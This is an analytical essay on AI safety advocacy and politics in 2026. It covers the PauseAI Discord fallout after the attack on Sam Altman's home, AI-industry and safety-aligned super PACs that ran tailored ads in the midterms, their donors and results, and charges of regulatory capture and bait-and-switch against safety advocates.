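Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Reporters soon linked him to messages on the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that he had posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quoted a message from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

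PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said that the suspect had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and given him a warning. He had held no role in the group, joined no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI banned him once it heard the news, and according to Fortune (2026), Discord banned him from the whole service for "off-platform behavior".

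The meaning of the 3 December message depends heavily on context. In a forum where members organise protests and petitions, "time to actually act" could mean attending a demonstration, but after a firebombing it reads like a threat. The statement does not identify which message the moderators flagged, so it is unclear whether anyone found this one worrying when he posted it.

Readers could also lose track of who was speaking. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that the server was a global public forum distinct from her group's channels. She also said that PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. That control over what spokespeople say does not extend to what strangers post on a server that carries the group's name.

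Deleting the messages would have made things worse because it would have looked like destroying evidence. PauseAI disclosed that a moderator had begun to remove them, as the group normally does when it bans someone, and that it stopped him when it realised the messages might matter to an investigation. By admitting this itself, PauseAI at least prevented a reporter from revealing it first.

Weiss-Blatt then pointed Goldman to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that such talk can radicalise anxious young people. Elmore's appeal, which was meant for activists, had reached Fortune's readers as background to an attempted firebombing.

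PauseAI's case shows that an outside event can suddenly draw readers to old messages that hardly anyone had read, and that the group cannot control which ones people look up. This was not tailoring, since nobody accused PauseAI of telling different audiences different things.

### How far leaks travel

No study appears to have measured how often people overhear AI campaigns' messages (p in the earlier formula) or learn that a sender says both things (q). Indirect evidence suggests both rates are very low for ordinary voters and high for people who work on AI policy.

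Marwick and boyd note that nearly every tweet has relatively few readers, although its author can't know who they are. Forum posts about AI strategy are unlikely to be read more widely. Most people in Engagious' focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face hack, one of the biggest AI stories of the summer, so they almost certainly would not hear about a wording test by a small nonprofit. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make content about AI safety, told Transformer that the public's reaction to the movement is mostly "Who are you guys?"

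A few messages reach enormous numbers of people, as Jacob Coxon's resignation warning did. He wanted it to be heard widely, but its reach shows how far a leaked message could spread if it were striking enough.

The average value of p can therefore be low even when a few messages leak widely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 tailored messages reach 0.1 percent of the people they were not meant for, and one reaches 30 percent. The average is then only 0.4 percent. With q at half of p and the formula's other original numbers, leakage would reduce support by about 0.05 points, so most of even the small 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would remain. But if each message has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of leaking widely, an organisation that sends 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one such leak. That leak could damage trust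 in the whole organisation, including among people who liked its other messages.

For journalists, congressional staff and rival advocates, p may be closer to one. They follow the same newsletters, and some search for such material as part of their job. They also hold firm opinions about groups most voters couldn't name. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark Transformer quoted, that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists are "the devil".

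These readers are also more likely to learn about both versions at once. A voter who sees a reposted clip usually sees only one message, but a reporter writing about tailoring puts the two side by side, as The Hill did with the Alliance's ads. If everyone who overhears a message learns that the sender says both, q equals p. With the original numbers, tailoring then breaks even when one person in nine overhears, instead of about one in six or seven. That makes tailoring messages for legislators' offices look like a mistake. But the losses per person may be smaller there, because political professionals tailor messages themselves and may not be shocked when others do, though nobody seems to have tested this.

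Staff and journalists can also pass on what they find. A senator's aide who distrusts a group may advise against its amendment, which would affect voters who have never heard of the group. A campaign that counts only the voters who overhear its messages will underestimate how much leaks harm it.

All this assumes that leaks spread by themselves. An opponent with an advertising budget would need only a recording to show progressives the ad that a group made for conservatives. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by investors and AI executives, says it has raised more than $75 million. If it used part of that to expose tailored messages, p would depend on how much it was willing to spend, and a campaign could learn very little about its own risk from past leaks.

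## Paired party super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Leading the Future had a reason not to criticize other groups' tailored messages, because it ran many of its own. In the 2026 midterm elections, Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, each had separate super PACs for the two parties. Leading the Future supported Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First supported Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Republicans through Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart.

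The networks disagree mainly about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Leading the Future supports preemption, while Public First defends the state laws and wants stricter safeguards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found their positions closer than their rivalry suggests. Both say they support some rules, and Public First's Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could preempt state ones.

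American election ads must name the committee that paid for them. A network with only one committee would have had to put the same name on ads praising Donald Trump in one state and ads criticizing him in another. With two committees, Republicans see only the name "Defending Our Values" and Democrats see only "Jobs and Democracy". Neither name contains a reference to AI or to the other committee.

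### What the ads told voters

The Alliance for Secure AI's television spots gave each side a reason to worry about AI. But the super PACs' ads mostly gave voters reasons to elect a candidate, usually ones unrelated to AI. The table shows some of the ads.

| Network | Committee | Candidate | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | American Mission | For Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | He is a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" |
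| Leading the Future | Think Big | Against Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | His tech company works for ICE |
| Leading the Future | Think Big | For Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, Democrats, Illinois | They voted for the Affordable Care Act |
| Public First | Defending Our Values | For Celeste Maloy, Republican, Utah | Trump says she "will never let you down" |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy | For Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | She fights immigration raids and holds Trump accountable |
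| Public First | Jobs and Democracy | For Alex Bores | The billionaires attacking him "prop up ICE raids" |

ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The wording of the Gober ad comes from The Texas Tribune (2026), and NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* describes the ads for and against Democrats. The Los Angeles Times quotes the Maloy ad without naming the committee behind it, but Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, lists about $1 million from Defending Our Values in support of Maloy, so that committee almost certainly paid for the ad.

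Matching ads to committees takes this kind of research because official records list payments but not the content of the ads. For example, one filing by Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reports $53,087.87 for mailers about Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in Texas. The filing was public the night the committee submitted it, but it does not include the text of the mailer. News reports can also be wrong about who paid. In March the Associated Press reported that Jobs and Democracy had spent about $1 million against Jackson (Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). White's tracker, which includes donations from as late as June, shows no spending by Public First against any Democrat.

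Public First's ads for Maloy and Foushee are the clearest pair, presenting Trump's approval as a reason to vote for Maloy and opposition to Trump as a reason to vote for Foushee. The ads don't strictly contradict each other, since Trump can trust Maloy while Foushee tries to hold him accountable, but hardly anyone could sincerely find both reasons persuasive. Public First presumably supported both women because of their work on AI, which neither message in the table mentions.

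According to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, Leading the Future released its first two candidate ads together in late 2025. One supported Gober, and the other attacked Bores for wanting New York to regulate AI. That attack was about the network's own subject, but by February Think Big was attacking Bores over immigration instead. He had once worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for ICE, and says he quit because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers. The network was therefore appealing to opposite sides of the immigration debate and condemning Bores for a weaker connection to Palantir than its own donor had.

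Praise and criticism of Trump were common in campaign ads in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which analyses campaign advertising, found that 55 percent of broadcast ad airings in House and Senate races mentioned him, including over 70 percent of those for Republicans and 50 percent of those for Democrats. A voter who noticed that Public First had both praised and criticised Trump might therefore not have cared.

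Nobody seems to have counted how many of the ads mentioned AI. NBC News reported during the early primaries that none had, but Think Big's first ad against Bores did. The Texas Tribune said that most did not. According to The Nation (2026), none of the ads for Foushee mentioned AI, although she sits on a House Democratic commission on AI and her district was arguing about a new data center. Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that worries about the cost of living and corruption are inseparable from AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the debate was still at an early stage.

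The Public First network relied on subjects other than AI when it wanted votes, but the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, did talk about AI when it was not trying to elect anyone. Telecom Live's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz* describes an ad that asked people in New Jersey to tell their congressman, Josh Gottheimer, to oppose a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams. The network evidently thought that talking about AI could persuade people to call a congressman.

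### Who paid

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Axios, 2026).

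Public First's money is harder to trace. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which can legally keep its donors secret. Reporters widely assumed that the gift would pay for election ads, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using it to influence federal elections. Neither organization had corrected the press, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions.

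The restricted money may still have helped the network's election work indirectly. A nonprofit of this kind cannot make politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on politics. On that reading, every dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education let the nonprofit spend almost another dollar from other sources on elections. Transformer cautions that the true limit could be much lower.

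Anthropic employees also gave directly to the super PACs. White's tracker lists $3.15 million from six of them, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. These donations support the claim that people at Anthropic helped pay for the election ads, but not that the company's $20 million did.

Reports differ on how much Anthropic gave. When Public First Action announced in June that it had raised over $80 million, a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). In November, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) put the company's total at $40 million. Both can be right if Anthropic gave another $20 million after June. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stipulated that its money could not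 go to elections.

Spending totals differ even more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, gives more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Stan cites a tracker's total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, and Gage cites another tracker's total of $72.3 million. Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. Trackers of federal races leave out issue ads and state races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida. But some figures are hard to reconcile. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone, almost as much as Gage gives for the whole pro-industry side over the entire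 cycle.

### The dispute over undisclosed donors

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. None of that money could have been Anthropic's, so it came from undisclosed donors. Transformer found this ironic because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. A super PAC must name its donors, but when a nonprofit gives it money, it only has to name the nonprofit.

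Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Its spokesman said the group was speaking up for Americans who want safeguards, while opponents of regulation were trying to buy the election. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given the super PACs $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that wants AI companies to disclose more than is standard.

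The Republican committee, Defending Our Values, relied on the nonprofit Public First Action most heavily. By the end of September it had raised $8.41 million, about 94 percent of it from the nonprofit, according to figures in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). A Utah Republican who looked up the sponsor of the Maloy ad would have found the nonprofit's name but very little about who had paid.

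Leading the Future looks better on this point because its super PACs name all their donors, but it has been accused of hiding where the money went. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group. The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90 percent of their spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations whose official addresses are mail centers. If so, the public cannot tell which firms made the ads.

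### New York's 12th district

The networks mostly avoided each other's races in the primaries, except for one in Manhattan. Alex Bores was one of several candidates to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from a seat so safely Democratic that the primary would decide it. As a state assemblyman, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after persuading legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the weaker law. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

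Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Jobs and Democracy put in $450,000 to help him (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Think Big then ran its ad about ICE, and Jobs and Democracy replied that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Jobs and Democracy did not explain that the billionaires wanted a lighter AI law. Voters who saw only these two ads would have thought the fight was about immigration.

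Both sides did discuss AI later. Jobs and Democracy praised Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the danger of unregulated AI and written a law against it. An ad from Leading the Future's side attacked Bores, a safety advocate, by appealing to people who wanted AI to be safe for children. It reminded voters that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency financier, had once helped Bores, and asked whether he should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

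Accounts of the spending differ, but most are compatible. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. White's tracker shows that Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million for him, bringing the two networks' total to $21.3 million, which matches Sledge's figure. Stan and NDTV Profit put Public First's share at about $15 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million from three AI-focused committees that supported him. One of these was probably Dream NYC, whose biggest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee. By any of these counts, the AI-focused groups supporting Bores spent well over what Leading the Future did.

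Bores still lost on 23 June, finishing a close second. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39 percent. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

The race is poor evidence that Leading the Future's ads work, although the group could claim to have beaten its main target. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted strict rules could choose him. It is also unclear whether the ICE attack hurt Bores more than the national attention from so much spending helped him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise warned against reading the result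 as a simple win for AI super PAC money.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to know that they would become targets if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that they would have allies. Politicians could see both signals in the spending records whatever the ads were about, which may explain why the networks were content to run ads on immigration.

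The race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees protested so strongly afterwards that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

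### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. Public First supported 17, and 10 won. On those figures, 85 percent of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59 percent of Public First's.

A super PAC can get a high success rate by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED's reporting, which Stan cites. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, lost all three of the competitive races that Gage counts.

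Gage lists 13 general election results for candidates the networks had supported in November or in an earlier primary. The results differ greatly by party.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won (Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener), 0 lost | 1 won (Ricketts), 4 lost (De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer) |
| Leading the Future | 1 won (Moskowitz), 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost (Graham, Flint, Buckhout) |

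All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had supported them. These are only 13 of the 65 candidates, and Gage probably chose them because they were notable. Still, they suggest that party mattered far more than AI policy on a night when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

Florida's 25th district is the best example. In the primaries, Think Big, whose network wants light AI rules, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Defending Our Values, whose network wants strict ones, supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz beat Singer in the general election, even though voters were supposedly turning against the AI industry.

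Even candidates who win may not support the policies their sponsors wanted. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the super PAC's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

### Contradiction, AI money or neither

Voters could have punished candidates because a network had told different people different things, because the money came from the AI industry, or for unrelated reasons. The election results alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but there is some evidence about each.

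There is almost no sign that voters punished the contradiction between paired ads. To do so, they would have had to learn that the same sponsor had run both. The Los Angeles Times opened an article by quoting the Maloy ad and one for an Oregon Democrat, and a few reporters wrote about the paired committees. No candidate appears to have used a pair against an opponent. The experiments on mistargeted appeals offer little guidance, because a Democrat in North Carolina was unlikely to see an ad meant for Republicans in Utah.

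Opponents attacked the money instead. Nida Allam, Foushee's primary challenger, criticised her because an AI-linked group was spending to help her, and the progressive group Justice Democrats ran an ad on the same theme. Foushee won narrowly, though the attack may have lost her some votes. Lasher's remark about the two companies also concerned their interest in the seat, not what their allies had told voters elsewhere.

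The strongest evidence that AI money hurts candidates comes from South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But South Carolina was not the only Republican state to swing sharply. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats also won nearly all the statewide races in Texas. Building the Future also entered the South Carolina race only in its last weeks, and if committees fund candidates who are already in trouble, their money will seem to cause the losses. The nickname may also have worked because people dislike data centers, regardless of who paid for the ads.

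Data centers were certainly unpopular with voters, who opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates how much the issue decided votes, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. Earlier in the year, a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues. Opinion may also have shifted between the two polls, since the news about AI became much more alarming over the summer.

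Jimmy Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles is harder to attribute to the Democratic wave, because he was a Democrat who lost to another candidate on the left, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants to make AI money a political liability, spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 to help her. The result might show that the group's argument persuaded voters, or only that it spent enough to unseat a congressman.

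Researchers could settle much of this with better data. They could start by matching transcripts of the ads to the committees that paid for them, which would show how many ads mentioned AI and how many praised or attacked Trump. They could then survey voters on whether they knew who sponsored the ads in their district and whether they had heard of the sponsor's other committee. If hardly anyone had, contradictory messages could not have lost many votes.

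To measure the effect of AI money, researchers could compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the super PACs got involved. They would also need to compare these candidates with similar ones from the same party who received no AI money. Eight Republicans are too few. If results usually missed forecasts by about five points for unrelated reasons (an invented figure), the average for eight candidates would be uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction, enough to hide a penalty that could decide a close race. With 25 candidates, the uncertainty would fall to about two points.

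An experiment could separate the two penalties. Researchers could show Democrats the ad for Foushee and divide them at random into four groups. The first would learn nothing more, the second would learn that people at an AI company had helped pay for the ad, the third would learn that the same network had quoted Trump's praise of a Republican, and the fourth would learn both facts. If only the information about Trump lowered support, the two-party design would be the problem. Dropping its Republican committee would not reduce Public First's trouble with Democrats if only the information about the AI company lowered support.

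## Charges of opportunism and bait-and-switch

In the midterms, opponents of candidates backed by AI super PACs mostly ignored what the ads said and attacked the people who paid for them. Critics of AI safety advocates often argue the same way. Listeners who are led to suspect an advocate's motives may dismiss her arguments without examining them.

The charges of opportunism and bait-and-switch are easy to confuse. The opportunism charge is that an advocate doesn't believe the reason she gives. The bait-and-switch charge is that she wins support on one concern and uses it to pursue a different, undisclosed goal. Suppose a campaigner sincerely worries about chatbots that harm children, collects parents' signatures for a law on such chatbots, and then uses the signatures to lobby for a halt to AI development. She is not an opportunist, because she meant what she said about children, but the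 parents could fairly accuse her of a bait-and-switch.

### How suspicion affects a listener

In consumer research, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn how persuaders operate and use this *persuasion knowledge* to cope with persuasion attempts. This knowledge shapes their opinion of both the product and the seller. A shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales tactic may think less of the shoes, the shop or both. Likewise, someone who decides that an AI campaign is playing on her fears may turn against the campaign, the law it supports or both.

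*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that in most studies persuasion knowledge made people more resistant and less favourable to what marketers did. The results varied considerably, though, and people may not judge a law on AI the way they judge a brand.

Listeners also discount a speaker who stands to gain. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that readers should have "a modicum of skepticism" about Dario Amodei's motives for seeking regulation, because he has so much money at stake. Some discount is reasonable, and an example with invented numbers shows how large it might be. A listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A speaker with nothing to gain would warn her 80 percent of the time if it was dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't, so his warning should raise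 her estimate to 67 percent. A company that profits from sounding alarmed might warn her just as often if the system was dangerous, but 40 percent of the time if it wasn't. Its warning is weaker evidence of danger, but should still raise her estimate to 33 percent.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some even feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by comparing it to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they get more customers when the bars are shut. Yandle thought such regulation was most likely to succeed when a widespread public concern had a "solution"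 that also moved money to a particular group.

The theory doesn't require the two groups to cooperate or the Baptists to know that the bootleggers are on their side, and it doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by someone who worked in several administrations, adds that which moral arguments succeed can vary dramatically depending on who is in power. Companies therefore have a reason to tailor these arguments to each government.

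In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source software. He compares this to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported to rein in banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but they might have grown without the law, so their size does not show that they captured it.

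Andreessen also calls people bootleggers if they receive a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic". This changes the theory, because Yandle's bootleggers profit from the law itself, while a researcher with a grant to study AI risk gets paid whether or not a law passes. By Andreessen's broader definition, nearly everyone who works full time for a cause is a bootlegger, including people paid to oppose regulation. The writer Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on the essay, objects that one of its examples, a Stanford project, found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

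Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He also has a financial stake, since his firm invests in startups that rules might burden. He said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", but a spokesperson for the firm declined to say which companies he meant (Fortune, 2023).

### Warnings that might favour the company

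On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that a company or industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted by 404 Media.

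Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that damaging startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

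The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted SB 53 in order to crush startups, but the law could still give Anthropic some advantage. If compliance cost every company a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold but only about 0.14 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. A company that already publishes its safety protocols also has less to change than a rival that doesn't.

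Amodei's statement was itself a tailored message. It praised Vice President JD Vance and President Trump's AI plan, warned against selling chips to China, and cited a conservative think tank's finding that Anthropic's model was less politically biased than most. This may all be sincere, but the 2018 review of Yandle's theory would predict the same message from a company addressing a Republican administration.

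Axios's *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks's accusation was hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles with their own interest in light regulation.

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the dispute resumed in August 2026. Sacks repeated the accusation and said that an agency for AI would make models wait in long queues for testing and approval. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn sided with Amodei and compared AI companies to restaurants, arguing that big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

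Sacks's argument is stronger against approval requirements than against disclosure laws. A long wait for approval could ruin a startup with one product and little cash, while Anthropic could support itself by selling its existing models. A duty to publish safety protocols doesn't impose that wait. So a company's support for a disclosure law is only weak evidence of whether it seeks regulatory capture, and a better indication is its position on who should need approval, and above what size.

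Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety advocate who used to work at OpenAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

By September 2026 critics were accusing even people who had left the industry of seeking regulatory capture. The Daily Wire called Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic "an op" meant to bring about regulation that would eliminate Anthropic's competitors. It noted that he had worked there for five months at most, and that officers of three advocacy groups shared his post within 15 minutes. All three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

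This evidence is circumstantial. People who work on the same cause often have the same funders and follow the same news, so they might have shared the post quickly without any plan. Coxon denied coordinating with anyone. He also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Anthropic would have gained little from that message shortly before selling its shares to the public.

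### Everyday harms as a way in

Other critics think the safety groups are hiding their aims. Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused them of manipulation in posts on the 2023 message tests, and Sacks blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. A narrower charge is that groups worried about extinction talk about children, jobs or data centres to recruit people who would not join them over extinction.

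The best evidence for the bait-and-switch charge comes from advocates' own advice. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They propose campaigning on everyday harms first and broader safety rules later, which is close to what the critics describe.

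One reply is that the everyday harms are real, and a person can care about both a child's safety and human survival. The strategy is also public, so it is hard to call it a conspiracy. But hardly any parents read strategy papers, so telling them in the appeal itself would protect them more than publishing the strategy does. The script that Engagious tested avoids this problem because it starts with present harms but describes catastrophic risk before the policy requests.

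Organisations are harder to mislead than individuals. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute promoted a declaration of AI priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Its endorsers included Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, labour unions and a conservative think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, but a union can easily find out what the institute worries about before signing. Someone who watches a short video about AI and jobs may not know that a safety group funded it, and even people who look up a group's backers may find that some donors are undisclosed, as with Public First.

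The Daily Wire's article also makes the reverse accusation. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, responded to Coxon's warning with a video that called for a pause and for sharing out AI companies' profits. The article treats his alarm about extinction as the bait and socialism as the real goal. El-Sayed may well have cared more about sharing out the profits, but he did not hide that goal, since he stated both in the same video.

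### Extinction talk as a distraction

AI ethics critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of diverting attention on purpose. He writes that tobacco companies used to ask for more evidence of current harm, while AI executives "shift attention towards potential threats".

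Kayser-Bril relies mostly on the order of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts the executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting and thinks they probably just saw that the story worked.

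The order of events doesn't show that the warnings weakened the Act. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that each step of the distraction argument needs evidence. Someone making the argument has to show that talk of extinction caused a change, such as more hype or more influence for technology executives, and that this change reduced efforts against present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the growth in hype and investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms, as could warnings that explicitly play those harms down.

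Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

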